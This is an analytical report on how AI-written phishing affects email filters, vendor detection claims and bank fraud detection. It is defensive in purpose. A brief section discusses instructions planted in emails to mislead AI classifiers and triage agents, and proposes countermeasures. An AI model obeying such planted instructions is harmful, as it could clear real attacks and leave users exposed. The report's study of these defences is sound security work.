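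Evidence from actual attacks is stronger for other kits. EvilTokens, which sells for $600 to $1,500, writes a separate lure for each victim. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports that its attacks rose by 1,380% in early 2026 compared with the year before. Increases that large often start from a small base, and the rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it. But the attacks did have victims, and *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. SC Media's account covers personalisation but not retrying, which is a separate ability. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) describes another service, Athena StealthRoute, which has a built-in "AI Studio".

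Attackers also adapt without AI. One campaign sent up to 2.37 million emails each weekday, using invisible characters to split the financial words that filters look for, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026).

Tools for automatic retrying are on sale, but there is little public evidence of how often they succeed. A defender should probably assume that attackers have the feedback anyway. Getting it takes one mailbox and some patience, and legitimate marketers have tested their emails this way for years.

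### Retraining on generated variants

Defenders can use language models to write variants too, and train on them before attackers send any. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, trained a Llama model on real phishing emails, with a second model judging how realistic its output was. They used ChatGPT to discard the emails that didn't look like phishing, searched the rest for new themes and fed those into another round. Then they retrained three small detectors on the results and measured how often phishing got past them when a character-level attack made small changes to the spelling.

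| Detector | Attack success before | After retraining on PEEK's emails | After retraining on two other generated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 67% | 41% | 18% and 88% |
| SQ | 37% | 19% | 74% and 67% |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 9% | 27% and 33% |

Retraining on PEEK's emails cut the attack's success by roughly 40–50%. Retraining on the other two sets, which also came from language models, made the detector easier to attack in five cases out of six. The exception, ALBERT's 18%, looks better than it is because that version was only 59% accurate before any attack. Generated training data can evidently do harm, and a defender has to attack the retrained detector to find out whether it has. The detectors also started with very low accuracy, between 32% and 54%, so a good commercial filter would probably gain less.

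*Next-Generation Phishing* also reported gains from training on rewritten emails. The accuracy of three simple classifiers on rewritten phishing rose by about 10–13%, and the best reached 94.4%. But that test contained only phishing, so a classifier that had just become more likely to label any email as phishing would have improved as much.

### Cleaning up the text

A filter can undo some tricks before it classifies a message. It can strip invisible characters, replace lookalike letters, correct spelling and separate run-together words. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, added spelling correction and word separation to a set of ordinary classifiers. "Settlment" becomes "settlement", so the classifier recognises a word from its training.

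On a later set of 22,458 harmless and 4,491 phishing emails, the system's reported accuracy was 94.26% and its F1-score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 84.39%. These figures imply that it caught about 93% of the phishing and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the harmless mail. In the example company with a million messages a day, that would mean about 55,000 false alarms daily, so the cleaning should be used with a much better detector after it.

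Normalizing the text before filtering is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and prevents attackers from using a whole class of easy changes. In the campaign that used invisible characters, removing them would restore the words the filter was built to detect. Normalization doesn't help against a fluent rewrite by a language model, which has no misspellings to correct.

### Giving the attacker less to learn from

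Filters can make it harder for attackers to learn from failure by quarantining a message without telling the sender, or by changing their verdict some time after delivery. But honest senders need to know when an invoice hasn't arrived, and an attacker who owns the test mailbox can see whether a message arrived without an error message.

A better way to withhold feedback is to make the verdict depend on the recipient. If the target's filter also checks whether sender and recipient have written to each other before, a variant that passes in the attacker's own mailbox may still fail at the target. If such a variant had only a 50% chance of passing there, the 64% chance from fifty tries would drop to 32%. The 50% is invented, and none of these experiments measured the real figure, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

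Abnormal AI recommends this kind of evidence, which it calls behavioural. Its competitor Proofpoint argues that generative AI is erasing behavioural clues too, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Proofpoint promotes detection based on intent. Each company's argument favours its own product. Proofpoint has a point about tone and writing style, which a model can copy. A model can't create a three-year correspondence with the accounts department, but an attacker who takes over a real supplier's account gains access to one.

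### Linking the variants

Fifty differently worded lures may all lead to the same fake login page. If the filter groups messages by link destination, sending server or bank account, blocking one variant blocks them all. The verdicts become highly correlated, which helps the defender, and the attacker has to pay for new infrastructure before trying again.

The largest measured gain comes from disrupting the infrastructure attackers use. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that email volume from Tycoon2FA, a phishing service many criminals share, fell by 92% between the start of an operation to disrupt it and the end of June 2026. Tycoon2FA's share of phishing sites that hide behind a CAPTCHA also fell, from 41% in March to 12% in June.

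The operation may not have caused all of the 92% drop. Microsoft also recorded a fall from about 23 million emails in November 2025 to 9 million in January 2026, followed by a partial recovery, and the service moved to new kinds of domain several times in early 2026. The 92% also covers only one service, and some of its customers have presumably gone elsewhere. Even so, no retraining experiment has produced a drop nearly as large, and better prose would not have helped the attackers.

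### Keeping the email apart from the instructions

The operator can defend against instructions planted in an email by clearly marking the email as material to analyse, accepting only a fixed set of labels as output and never letting the model overrule a block by another layer. A separate check can look for text addressed to a model and count it as evidence of an attack. The December 2025 experiment asked the model for one of two labels but tested no other defence, so it can't show how much these measures add.

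The safest assumption is that some planted instructions will work, so it is important to limit what the model can do. If the model only adds a score to those of other layers, a successful injection removes only one signal. But Microsoft's triage agent can close a user's report as a false alarm, so fooling it could remove the last check on a real attack.

### A fair test in which both sides move

Most of these experiments let only one side adapt. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) comes closer to a real contest. It simulates attackers whose strategies evolve according to how well they work, and in some runs it periodically updates what the victims know. But its attackers adapt to simulated people, not to a filter. A test of a filter could work like this:

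1. **Fix the material.** Take, say, 200 lures, each with a stated aim such as changing a supplier's bank details, and a large set of recent, private harmless mail that is partly AI-written. People who don't know the verdicts check that every passing variant still pursues its aim. Otherwise the attacker can win by writing something harmless.
2. **State the attacker's view and budget.** For example, the attacker sees only delivered or blocked, and gets fifty tries per lure, five sending accounts and two domains. *Every Character Counts* (2025) sets out the first part clearly, with an attacker who sees only the verdict and has an edit limit of 10%.
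3. **State the defender's budget.** This covers the false-positive rate, the cost per message, the hours of review and how often the defender may retrain. *CyberCane* allows false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% or 2%, sets the threshold on harmless mail available at the start and then reports how far the rate on the organisation's own mail exceeds the allowance. Those allowances are far too generous for a whole company's mail, but the method works at any level.
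4. **Take turns.** The attacker searches for passing variants. The defender sees the blocked messages and a realistic share of user reports, then updates the detector. The attacker starts again with new lures and a fresh budget. The testers measure after each side's move, because whoever moved last will look better.
5. **Run controls.** Resend some lures unchanged, to see how much of the attacker's success is due to random verdicts. Run every email that has a planted instruction without it as well. Keep at least one writing model out of the defender's training data.
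6. **Report curves, not one number.** Give the share of lures that the detector still blocks after 1, 10 and 50 tries, together with the false-positive rate on new harmless mail and what each side spent. The defender is keeping pace if the curve is no lower in later rounds, at the same false-positive rate and cost.

Such a test would be cheap to run. Two hundred lures with fifty tries each make 10,000 messages a round, which Claude Opus 5.5 could screen for about $50, at half a cent each. Screening harmless mail would cost more, about $1,500 a round, because supporting a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless messages with no false positives. Getting permission to use that many recent private emails would be much harder than paying for the test.

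## Reading the results of deployed email security

Results available in 2026 differ on how well Microsoft's email filter works. Microsoft reports that its filter misses far fewer serious threats than any rival gateway. Proofpoint reports that Microsoft's filter misses more than a quarter of the threats Proofpoint's blocks. In an independent test by Virus Bulletin, even the basic version of Microsoft's filter stopped every phishing email. All three results come from real email, but the organisations counted different things, and Microsoft and Proofpoint both sell filters.

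Two university studies reported filters that stopped almost nothing. Those results depend heavily on how the researchers sent the emails.

### Three measurements of Microsoft's filters

Microsoft has compared Defender for Office 365 with other companies' products every quarter since July 2025, using its own records of customers' mail. Some customers put another company's gateway in front of Defender, so Microsoft can see what the gateway lets through. It counts the threats each gateway missed per 1,000 users and compares that with Defender's misses at customers who have no other gateway. Microsoft found that from February to April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats than the next-best gateway.

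That figure is a ratio, so it would be about the same if Defender missed 4 threats per 1,000 users and its rival 10, or if they missed 410 and 1,000. Microsoft also changed its definition of a miss. In July 2025, it counted a threat that was gone from the mailbox shortly after delivery as a miss for Defender but not for a gateway. By the time of its *From transparency to action*, it counted any threat not detected before delivery as a miss. Microsoft describes the gap as consistent across all four quarters, but it didn't use the same definition in all of them.

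Proofpoint ran its own filter alongside Microsoft's at 696 organisations between July 2025 and April 2026, and its results were much less favourable to Microsoft. In the median assessment, according to Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture*, 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft's filter. Proofpoint also counted a median of 408 "advanced" threats per 1,000 users a year that reached inboxes despite Microsoft's filter, or about 11 a day for a company with 10,000 employees. Phishing made up 70.5% of these advanced threats, malware 22.3% and BEC 5.4%, so the same company would receive roughly 220 BEC attacks a year.

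Virus Bulletin tests products that add to Microsoft's email filtering, and it measures Microsoft's own filter only to see what is left for those products to catch. Its *VB ESA* (2026) covers 2 to 18 May 2026 and uses Exchange Online Protection, Microsoft's basic filter, without Defender for Office 365. The filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages (0.4%), 6 of 234 malware samples (2.6%) and none of 3,704 phishing samples.

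| Source | Filter measured | Mail | What counted as a threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defender for Office 365 | Customers' mail, February to April 2026 | High-severity threats in Microsoft's records | 59% fewer misses than the next gateway |
| Proofpoint | Microsoft Defender | Mail at 696 organisations, July 2025 to April 2026 | Threats that Proofpoint blocked | Median of 27.1% passed Microsoft |
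| Virus Bulletin | Exchange Online Protection only | Mostly spam feeds, May 2026 | Samples in the feeds | 0.4% of spam and no phishing passed |

Proofpoint sells separate email gateways, and Microsoft gains if customers decide they don't need one. Virus Bulletin certifies add-on products, so a strong result for Microsoft's basic filter doesn't help the companies whose products it tests. That makes Virus Bulletin's count more credible, although it covers a narrower range of mail.

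### Who decides what is a threat

Microsoft's method seems to rely on Microsoft's own systems to recognise threats. An attack that gets past another gateway counts as a miss if Defender stops it, but an attack that gets past Defender doesn't count if Microsoft never finds out about it. Proofpoint has the same advantage in its own assessments, which start from the threats that Proofpoint blocked.

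Suppose filters A and B each recognise 800 threats in the same mail, 600 of which both recognise. A's maker can truthfully announce that B missed 200 of the 800 threats A recognised, or 25%, and B's maker can announce the same about A. Together the filters recognised 1,000 different threats, and each missed 200 of them, or 20%.

Neither company knows how many threats both filters missed. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the overlap gives an estimate of the total:

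total threats ≈ (recognised by A × recognised by B) / recognised by both

The estimated total here is 800 × 800 / 600, or about 1,067 attacks, so about 67 got past both filters. Real filters probably miss many of the same attacks, which would make the true number higher. Proofpoint says its analysis also counts the threats that the other filter caught and Proofpoint missed. Its published summary gives only the number that Proofpoint caught and the other filter missed, so readers can't do this calculation for Proofpoint and Microsoft.

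The two companies also measured different customers. An organisation that asks Proofpoint for an assessment may already be unhappy with its current filter. One that pays for a gateway in front of Defender may attract more attacks than one that doesn't. Dividing by the number of users doesn't correct for either difference.

Proofpoint objects that Microsoft sees only the mail left after a gateway has filtered it. That is a good reason not to calculate a gateway's detection rate from Microsoft's data, which omits the threats the gateway blocked. It is a weaker objection to the 59%, because a gateway's misses are in the mail it let through. The bigger problem is that Microsoft decides which of those emails are threats.

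Proofpoint's figures also differ from Microsoft's ranking. Proofpoint counted fewer missed threats per 1,000 users behind Cisco's filter (238) and Trend Micro's (320) than behind Microsoft's (408). Barracuda, Mimecast and Google missed more than Microsoft, between 455 and 505. Proofpoint puts its own misses at about one in five million messages, but it can only count the misses it learns about.

An organisation could settle the matter by running both filters on the same incoming mail and having people who don't know the verdicts label a sample. The sample should include messages on which the filters disagree and messages that both let through. Proofpoint recommends some of the necessary conditions: using the same dates for every product, letting the customer export raw data, and clearly separating automatic catches from those made by staff. It also acknowledges that nobody should take a vendor's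 comparison with its rivals on trust.

### Counting messages or counting threats

The gap between Proofpoint's 27.1% and Virus Bulletin's 0.4% is much larger than labelling would normally produce. Most of it probably comes from differences in the type of mail.

Project Honey Pot supplied 84% of Virus Bulletin's spam. It collects mail sent to addresses that exist only to attract spammers. No real person uses these addresses, so attackers have nobody to research and write a tailored lure for, and nearly all the mail is bulk. Virus Bulletin's phishing samples all contain links that steal credentials or deliver malware, so they exclude the plain-text payment requests typical of BEC. A filter can do extremely well on this mail and still miss many targeted attacks.

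Proofpoint also matches "unique threat IDs" between the two filters, which suggests that it counts distinct threats, while Virus Bulletin counts messages. In a hypothetical example, 73 bulk campaigns each send a company 1,000 messages, and 27 attackers each send one tailored message. A filter that stops all the bulk mail but none of the tailored mail blocks 99.96% of the messages (73,000 of 73,027) but misses 27% of the threats.

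The perfect phishing score depends partly on how Virus Bulletin counted blocked samples. It ran the samples through more than one test set-up and counted a sample as blocked if Microsoft quarantined it in at least one. In the set-up for one add-on, Elpha Secure, Microsoft 365 delivered only 7 of the 3,704 phishing samples (0.2%) to the inbox, but this shows that the same filter can handle the same message differently, which helps an attacker who keeps trying.

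The false-positive results are less reassuring. Microsoft's filter blocked 5 of 376 legitimate messages, or 1.3%. At that rate, the example company with a million messages would have 13,000 blocked a day. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 3%, and the test mail may not resemble an ordinary office's. Virus Bulletin warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft 365 from the results.

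Add-on vendors can describe the same result in two very different ways. Elpha Secure caught 107 of the 108 spam messages that Microsoft had let through, a detection rate of 99.1%. This raised the share of spam blocked from 99.58% to 99.99%, a gain of 0.41 percentage points. The detection rate would look better in an advertisement, but the percentage-point gain gives a buyer a better idea of how much the inbox would change.

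### Check Point's objection

Microsoft runs a separate comparison for add-ons that filter mail after Defender. It counts a catch when an add-on moves a message from where Defender put it. Between February and April 2026, add-ons increased catches by an average of 0.13% for malicious mail, 0.28% for spam and 16.85% for promotional mail.

Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that this method ignores most of what the company's product does. Check Point's filter holds each message before delivery and quarantines malicious ones, but Microsoft counts only the messages a filter moves out of a mailbox after delivery. Check Point's filter would score zero if it stopped every attack before delivery.

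This is a sound objection to Check Point's score if Check Point describes its product accurately. Microsoft revised its method for December 2025, partly because some products take mail out of the normal flow and then return it. But according to Microsoft's *Clarity in complexity*, that change was meant to stop a threat from counting as a catch for both products. The change didn't give an add-on credit for threats the add-on had blocked before delivery.

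The objection doesn't affect the 59%, which comes from the comparison of gateways. Check Point also has a product to sell, and it supports its case by citing a ranking by the research firm Gartner, in which it placed first among 14 vendors and Microsoft tied for eighth. The ranking is based on scores awarded by Gartner's analysts, so it doesn't measure how many attacks each product caught.

### Removal after delivery

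Post-delivery removal, which Microsoft calls zero-hour auto purge, lets a filter correct some of its mistakes. It works no matter how well written the lure is, but it can't undo a click made before the message is removed.

Microsoft has published figures on this that are easy to misread:

| Report | Removed by Defender | Removed by add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 45% | 55% |
| March 2026 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
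| February to April 2026 | 96.03% | About 4% |

The two columns add up to 100%, so they show each product's share of the malicious messages that were removed and leave out those that no product removed. If 1,000 malicious messages reach inboxes and the two products remove only 100 of them, 96 by Defender, then Defender's share is 96% but its removal rate is 9.6%. Microsoft nevertheless states on its product page that Defender removed 70.8% of "malicious mail found in the inbox", which most readers would take as a removal rate.

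Proofpoint makes a related mistake when it argues that a high share of the credit for Defender means more malicious mail initially got through. That share can rise because Defender removes more, because the add-ons remove less, or because Defender acts first.

The other figures do allow a rough check. Let *u* be the extra malicious mail that add-ons catch, as a fraction of Defender's total catch, and *s* Defender's share of removals after delivery. If the same add-on catches lie behind both figures, then

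Defender's removals after delivery / Defender's total catch ≈ *u* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

This gives about 0.6% for the March report, with *u* at 0.24%, and about 3% for February to April, with *u* at 0.13%. Both numbers are uncertain because they rely on averages across vendors, but the increase is large. Defender either became much better at finding its earlier mistakes or made more of them, and the published shares fit both explanations.

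How quickly threats are removed matters as much as how often. Proofpoint gives a median delay of 41.7 minutes, which would have left a recipient plenty of time to click, but it describes the delay in two incompatible ways. In a headline figure, it is the time Microsoft took to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, while in the text it is the time threats sat in Microsoft mailboxes before Proofpoint identified them. The first description means that Microsoft did eventually recognise the attacks, and the second means that the delay was partly Proofpoint's own.

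Some mail may not reach the filter. Proofpoint reports that attackers use delivery routes inside Microsoft 365 that skip the usual inspection, and that it has seen such messages arrive with no score or log entry. These attacks would be missing from Microsoft's benchmark. They would also get past a gateway such as Proofpoint's, so they give neither company's filter an advantage.

### Gmail's 99.9%

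Google publishes less detail. In *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (September 2025), it repeated that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. Google used the figure to reassure users in response to false reports of a major security problem.

A rate this high still lets a lot of spam through. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If those are 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day get through. As in Virus Bulletin's test, the percentage mostly reflects bulk mail, so Gmail could miss every tailored lure and still block 99.9% of the total if such lures were rare enough.

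Google also found that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This is better evidence of improvement than figures based only on the filter's verdicts, because users were reporting mail that the filter had delivered. But people can only report the scams they recognise, so reports would also have fallen if language models had made lures more convincing.

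A buyer can learn even less from counts of blocked attacks. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, with the monthly count falling from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. The decline could mean that criminals sent fewer emails or that Microsoft recognised fewer of them.

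### Two campus tests

Czybik and colleagues report that in the Braunschweig trial, the university's commercial spam filter and a second security system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

However, the university had exempted the researchers' sending server from the spam filter for the trial. If that exemption applied to these 3,949 emails, readers can learn almost nothing about the filter from the result. Where the paper describes the exemption, it refers to the passage with the filter result, so the researchers may have run a separate check, but the paper doesn't describe one. The number 3,949 also doesn't match any total in the paper's tables. The researchers sent 7,741 emails, of which 6,929 arrived, including 3,276 tailored ones.

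Even without the exemption, the filter would have been at a disadvantage because the links led to a page about phishing awareness, and opening them would have revealed nothing malicious. However, the researchers point out that the names of their invented senders would have been a reliable signal once someone had noticed the campaign. A filter that groups related messages might have stopped the later ones.

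*Phish-Master* (2025) describes a smaller test in Tencent's business email system. The researchers sent 100 AI-written phishing emails to graduate students in network security, and 99 arrived. Ten students, eight of them in their first year, fell for the emails.

The researchers in this study don't report exempting their emails from the filter, but they gave the attacker two large advantages. They assumed the attacker had already taken over an account inside the organisation, so the emails appeared to come from classmates and passed the sender checks. Before sending each email, they also tested it against SpamAssassin and had the model revise it until it passed. The scenario is realistic because criminals can buy kits that do something similar, but these emails are much harder for a filter to catch than emails from a stranger.

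The 99% figure doesn't measure how much the AI writing contributed, because the researchers didn't send human-written lures from the same accounts for comparison. A clumsy email from a real classmate's account might have arrived just as often. Their own analysis of about 500 earlier test emails supports this possibility, since SpamAssassin mainly flagged bad internet addresses, phishing links and faulty headers, none of which concern the body text.

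Neither study used harmless mail to measure the filter's false positives. Together they show that a well-written email from a trusted sender usually arrives, which is what a filter is supposed to allow. They don't give a miss rate for AI-written lures from outside senders.

### What caught an AI-obfuscated attack

In September 2025, Microsoft published details of a phishing campaign it had caught in August, whose attachment contained code that was probably written by AI. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send a message that looked like a file-sharing notification. The attachment was named to look like a PDF, but it was an image file of a type that can run code. The code resembled a business dashboard. Opening the file led to a page with a CAPTCHA, which would very probably have led to a fake login page.

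Microsoft didn't need to know whether AI had written the code. It lists five signals that it used to detect the campaign:

- The sender and visible recipient were the same, with the real targets in blind copy.
- The attachment had an unusual file type and a misleading name.
- It redirected to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing.
- The code was obfuscated, whatever the method.
- The phishing site tracked visitors and collected details about their browsers.

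None of these signals depends on how well the email was written, but some are easier for attackers to avoid than others. An attacker can simply stop addressing emails to the sender. A domain without a bad record costs money and stays clean only until someone reports it. Obfuscation is harder to give up, because without it a scanner could read the malicious code directly.

This is only one case, and Microsoft chose it from the campaigns it had detected. The campaign was limited in size and Microsoft blocked it, so it shows that AI-made disguise doesn't always work. The attackers also left plenty of evidence, including a file, a link and a website. A two-line request from a hijacked supplier's account would have produced none of the five signals.

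### Proofpoint's claim about behaviour

Microsoft concluded from this case that AI leaves infrastructure and behavioural signals largely intact. In October 2026, however, Proofpoint argued that AI is also erasing the behavioural signals that filters rely on. Its main example, as The Hacker News describes it, is an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each email came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different wording. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

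The example does show a weakness. A filter that compares each sender with past correspondence can't do much for an estate agent, whose job involves answering strangers. Reputation checks also found nothing wrong, because the accounts were real and the meeting link began at a genuine Google address.

But a first email from a stranger has never had a correspondence history, so AI didn't erase one here. AI probably made it easier to write 30 plausible enquiries. The attacker left other behavioural clues. One enquiry arrived at 2:58 in the morning and turned into a meeting invitation 13 minutes later, and the link redirected to an unrelated site. The article describes odd timing as one of the fading signals. A company-wide filter could also have detected 30 new contacts all making the same request.

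Proofpoint supports the claim with this campaign and national figures on fraud complaints. Neither shows how often behavioural filters miss attacks, or whether they miss more than they used to. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the claim, which helps to sell the "intent-based" email product it launched in March (Proofpoint, 2026). Yet another Proofpoint document (2026) still promotes a model of relationships between correspondents that looks for subtle changes in behaviour, so the company evidently still sees some use in such signals.

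A model can copy a signature or invent an earlier conversation as easily as it copies someone's tone, but it can't alter the defender's own records, such as when an account first appeared and which bank details a supplier has used. When there are no such records, as with new customers, a filter has to judge what the message asks for, so Proofpoint's approach makes sense in those cases.

### Whether AI sorts user reports well

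User reports can catch what the filter missed. Microsoft says analysts using its triage agent identify 6.5 times more malicious alerts, improve the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% and spend 53% more time on real threats.

The 77% is hard to interpret. If accuracy rose by 77% relative to its old level, the old level was at most about 56%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. That is close to guessing when the choice is between malicious and harmless. Microsoft may have meant something else, such as a reduction in errors. The 6.5 is also ambiguous, since it could reflect a better agent or just more reports checked in the same time.

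None of Microsoft's three numbers measures the share of real attacks that the agent closes as false alarms, which is the most important figure for safety. Suppose users report 1,000 emails, of which 50 are attacks. An agent with 98% accuracy would misclassify 20 emails. If all 20 were attacks, it would have closed 40% of the attacks that users reported.

Mistakes in reviewing reported emails could also make a filter look better than it is. In November 2025 Microsoft introduced another AI system to grade the emails that customers submit for review, in order to reduce manual checking. Such reviews are one way a company finds out what its filter missed. If the filter and the AI reviewer both classify a malicious email as harmless, it stays in the mailbox and the miss may never be counted. Regular human checks on a random sample of closed reports would show how often this happens.

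### Misses by human and AI authors

Microsoft, Proofpoint, Virus Bulletin and Google don't separate AI-written lures from human-written ones in these results. A rise in misses could therefore come from better writing, new infrastructure or more attacks, and a fall wouldn't show that filters can handle AI-written lures. The Braunschweig figure of 1 in 3,949 also combines the two kinds of lure.

AI-written lures may not be harder to catch than other phishing. In *Phish-Master*, the best of several simple detectors, a random forest, scored 99.9% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate when tested on AI-written phishing, but it caught only 12 of 100 phishing emails from real attacks on businesses. The training data and the old Enron mail in the tests may explain much of the difference. Even so, anyone who looked only at the AI-written lures, expecting them to be the main problem,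 would have badly overestimated the detector and missed its failure on the real attacks.

The large providers could measure the difference with data they already hold. They would estimate the AI-written share of two groups of malicious email: those the filter caught before delivery, and those it delivered and someone identified later. Hao and colleagues' method would work for both. If *c* is the AI-written share of the caught emails and *m* the share of the missed ones, then

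odds of missing an AI-written lure / odds of missing a human-written lure = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

For BEC, Hao and colleagues put *c* at 14% or more in April 2025. If *m* were 25%, an invented figure, the ratio would be about 2, so AI-written BEC would have had about twice the odds of getting through.

Hao and colleagues have published an estimate of the AI-written share of caught mail, and Baker and Cartier have published one for phishing that passed filters. The difference between the two estimates mainly reflects their different methods.

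Even a proper version would cover only the misses that someone eventually found. If AI-written lures also arouse less suspicion after delivery, they would be under-represented in *m*, and the ratio would be too low. Researchers could reduce that problem by examining a random sample of delivered mail, but attacks are so rare that they would have to read an enormous number of private messages to find a few.

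## Judging fraud detection in payments, calls and long conversations

If a lure gets past the email filter and deceives the recipient, the bank may still stop the payment, because its detector doesn't analyze the lure. This protection is weaker when victims make the payment themselves. Message filters have a related problem with scams that involve weeks of friendly conversation before anyone mentions money.

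### From score to decision

When a bank customer sends £5,000 to an account she has never paid before, the bank's detector compares the amount with her usual payments and the device with the ones she normally uses. It also checks how old the recipient's account is, who else has paid it, and whether it has links to mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. The order of recent events matters too. A login from a new phone, a changed password and a large transfer within ten minutes are much more suspicious together than any one alone.

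The bank then approves the payment, challenges it by asking for extra proof of identity, delays it while someone investigates, or refuses it. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount, and *C* the cost of refusing a genuine payment, including complaints and lost customers. Refusing is cheaper than approving if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* has to be above *C* / (*A* + *C*). If *C* is £50, an invented figure, the bank should refuse a £5,000 payment at a probability of about 1%, but a £50 payment only at 50%. A challenge annoys honest customers less than a refusal does, so the bank can use it at lower probabilities.

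But criminals can use a lure to get past the challenge. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, describes criminals who trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to shop online or add a stolen card to a digital wallet.

### Models trained on payment histories

Payment companies have begun to train models on billions of past payments, much as language models learn from text. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) grouped about six billion Visa transactions by card and put them in order. They trained a model to predict the details of each card's next payment, such as the merchant and the amount, and to detect whether the current payment was abnormal. The model trained on both tasks detected abnormal payments slightly better than one trained only on detection, presumably because learning what a cardholder usually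 buys makes an unusual payment easier to spot.

Ordinary language models are poorly suited to analyzing payment records. According to *TransactionGPT* (2025), which describes another Visa model, most fields in these records are numbers and codes, so skill with language adds cost but little benefit.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAgent*, addressed the slow updating of fraud detectors at Visa. Releasing a new detector takes at least several months, while the behaviour of cards and merchants can change within weeks. Their system leaves the detector unchanged and rebuilds a store of recent behaviour every week. A small add-on model looks up the relevant records for each payment and adjusts the detector's score. Language models helped to design the records, but none runs while a payment is waiting, and scoring 1,000 payments takes one or two milliseconds.

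When Stripe announced its own model in May 2025, it said that detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses had risen by 64%. In these attacks, criminals make many payments to find out which stolen cards still work. *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%.

All of these are companies' claims about their own systems:

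| Source | Baseline | Test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Visa's deployed system | Offline, on payments from late 2022 | 111% on a confidential metric |
| *TransactionGPT* | A Visa production model | Visa's transaction data | 22% on one business metric |
| Fang and colleagues | Four Visa detectors, one of them in production | Live payments | 8.9–14.2% on a confidential metric |
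| Stripe | Stripe's earlier models | Card testing on large businesses | Detection rate from 59% to 97% |

The smallest gain has the best evidence because Fang and colleagues' system scored live payments before anyone knew which were fraudulent. But Visa reports only the relative gain and withholds the absolute values, so its practical size is unclear. The 111% figure comes from an offline test on old data, and that model was not yet in full production.

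Stripe's figures are easier to interpret, since they imply that the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%. But neither source gives a false-positive rate. Card networks don't label card-testing payments, so Stripe had to develop its own labels, and the share missed probably excludes any attacks that Stripe failed to label. Card testing also involves bulk attempts and no lure, so the result is weak evidence about detecting fraud that depends on deceiving someone.

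### What the prevention rate leaves out

British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance, and lost £703.4 million to it. Unauthorised fraud is the kind in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. UK Finance sums up the result as 70p stopped in every £1 attempted. This is the prevention rate:

prevention rate = prevented value / (prevented value + lost value)

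It was about 67% in 2024, so it looks as though the banks gained ground. But criminals can raise this rate just by making more bad attempts. In an invented example, they begin with £200 million of skilled attempts and then add £200 million of crude ones:

| | Skilled attempts only | With crude attempts added |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | £200m | £400m |
| Prevented | £100m | £300m |
| Lost | £100m | £100m |
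| Prevention rate | 50% | 75% |

The detector is no better at stopping skilled fraud and the criminals take just as much money.

Something similar may have happened with British cards. Prevented card fraud rose from £1,190.6 million in 2024 to £1,333.3 million in 2025, while losses rose slightly, from £592.5 million to £594.9 million. The prevention rate therefore rose from 66.8% to 69.1%. The banks' detectors improved if the extra attempts were as hard to detect as the old ones, but may have stood still if the extra attempts were crude. The prevention rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it would be the same in both cases.

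Cheques are a more extreme example. Banks stopped 91% of attempted cheque fraud by value in 2019 and only 69% in 2023, yet losses fell from £53.6 million to £5.6 million because criminals attempted much less cheque fraud.

Retries could distort the rate as well. If a criminal tries a stolen card five times for the same £200 purchase, a bank that counts every refusal would report preventing £1,000 of fraud, although only £200 was at risk. Software that retries automatically would inflate the figure further.

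Measuring losses as a share of spending avoids these problems. UK Finance's ratio for cards was 5.7p lost per £100 spent in 2025, down from 6.0p in 2024 and 8.4p in 2016. This is reasonable evidence that card-fraud detection is keeping pace, though other measures, such as passcodes, may explain part of the fall.

### When the real customer pays

The £1.68 billion does not include any authorised payment scams. In such a scam, an accounts clerk who believes a fake invoice logs in from her own computer with her own password, and she passes every security check because she is the authorised user. The bank can still notice that the payee is new or that the receiving account looks like a mule account, but people and businesses often make legitimate payments to new accounts.

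UK Finance divides these scams by what the victim intends. In a malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a real supplier, solicitor or bank but sends the money to a criminal's account. In a malicious payee scam, the victim pays the intended person or company, which turns out to be fraudulent. This group includes fake investments, online purchases and romances. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Redirections made up just under a quarter of authorised losses, down from more than half in 2020.

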